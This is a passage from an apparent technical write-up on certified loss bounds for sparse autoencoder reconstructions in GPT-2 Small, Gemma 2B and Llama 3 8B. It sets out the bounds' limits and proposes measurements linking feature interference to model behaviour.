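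For layer 30 of Llama 3 8B, with 10,000 held-out samples and 95 percent confidence, the four terms are about 6.2, 0.9, 0.05 and 0.75 bits per token, which add up to a bound of 7.9 bits. The table lists results from smaller samples for three models.

| Bits per token | GPT-2 Small | Gemma 2B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out samples | 2,000 | 3,008 | 5,008 |
| Measured loss of the model | 7.189 | 5.938 | 5.300 |
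| Measured loss of the substitute | 7.385 | 6.410 | 6.214 |
| Direct bound on the model | 7.617 | 6.338 | 5.593 |
| Bound through the autoencoder | 9.179 | 8.340 | 8.240 |
| Loss of a uniform guess | 15.617 | 17.966 | 16.969 |

The direct bound is tighter because it uses the model's own measured loss, so it is the better choice for anyone who only wants to bound the loss. The bound through the autoencoder is useful for testing the reconstruction, since a poor reconstruction raises it. Reconstruction errors usually count about twice, because they increase the substitute's loss and appear again in the second term.

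Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal call a certificate informative if it is below the loss of a uniform guess. This is a low standard. The bound eventually meets it at layer 20 of Llama, even though the reconstruction there raises the loss from 5.3 to 8.7 bits and preserves the model's top prediction only 36 percent of the time. Even at layer 30, the top prediction stays the same only 67 percent of the time. At layers 4, 8, 12 and 16, the measured errors are so large that the bound would stay above the loss of a uniform guess even with unlimited data. Part of the problem may be that the test keeps 64 atoms per activation, which may not be how the autoencoder was designed to work.

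The certificate proves nothing about what a single feature means or does, as Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge. It depends on the features only through the reconstruction and the list of allowed atoms, so a dictionary whose atoms each mix several features can still get a good certificate. In the artificial tests by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, such a dictionary had a lower reconstruction error than the true directions, so it might well get a better certificate. The certificate also contains no limit on overlap.

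### Measurements that connect a bound to behaviour

A geometric bound can support a claim about behaviour only when combined with measurements of the steps between the geometry and the behaviour. The measurements that take the least compute use stored activations to estimate how often, and how strongly, each pair of features is active together in the kind of text the claim covers. These estimates should be combined with the directions the next layer uses to read the features, because the overlaps in the decoder may be quite different from the cross-talk.

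The next step is to measure how often interference changes a decision. With labelled examples, one can calculate a feature's readout with and without the contributions of the other active features, then apply the model's actual threshold or ReLU to both. The count should include errors that interference prevents as well as those it causes. Otherwise, interference that makes a detector more accurate could appear harmful.

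Showing that one feature disturbs another in the running model also requires an intervention. One can measure the side effects by changing the first feature by an amount that occurs naturally and recording how later features and output probabilities change. A change of the same size in a random direction is a suitable control. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) tries to forecast such effects from properties of the autoencoder. One could add the certified bound on a feature's interference to the predictors and test whether the forecasts improve on new features. If they don't, there is little reason to use the bound as a warning of side effects. Edits to several features at once need a separate measurement of their joint effect.

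Finally, any claim that relies on a dictionary should come with two measurements: how much the loss rises, and what share of top predictions change, when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the activation. If a third of them change, as at layer 30 of Llama, much of what drives the model's predictions may lie in the part of the activation that the dictionary leaves out, which a bound on interference between the dictionary's atoms does not cover.
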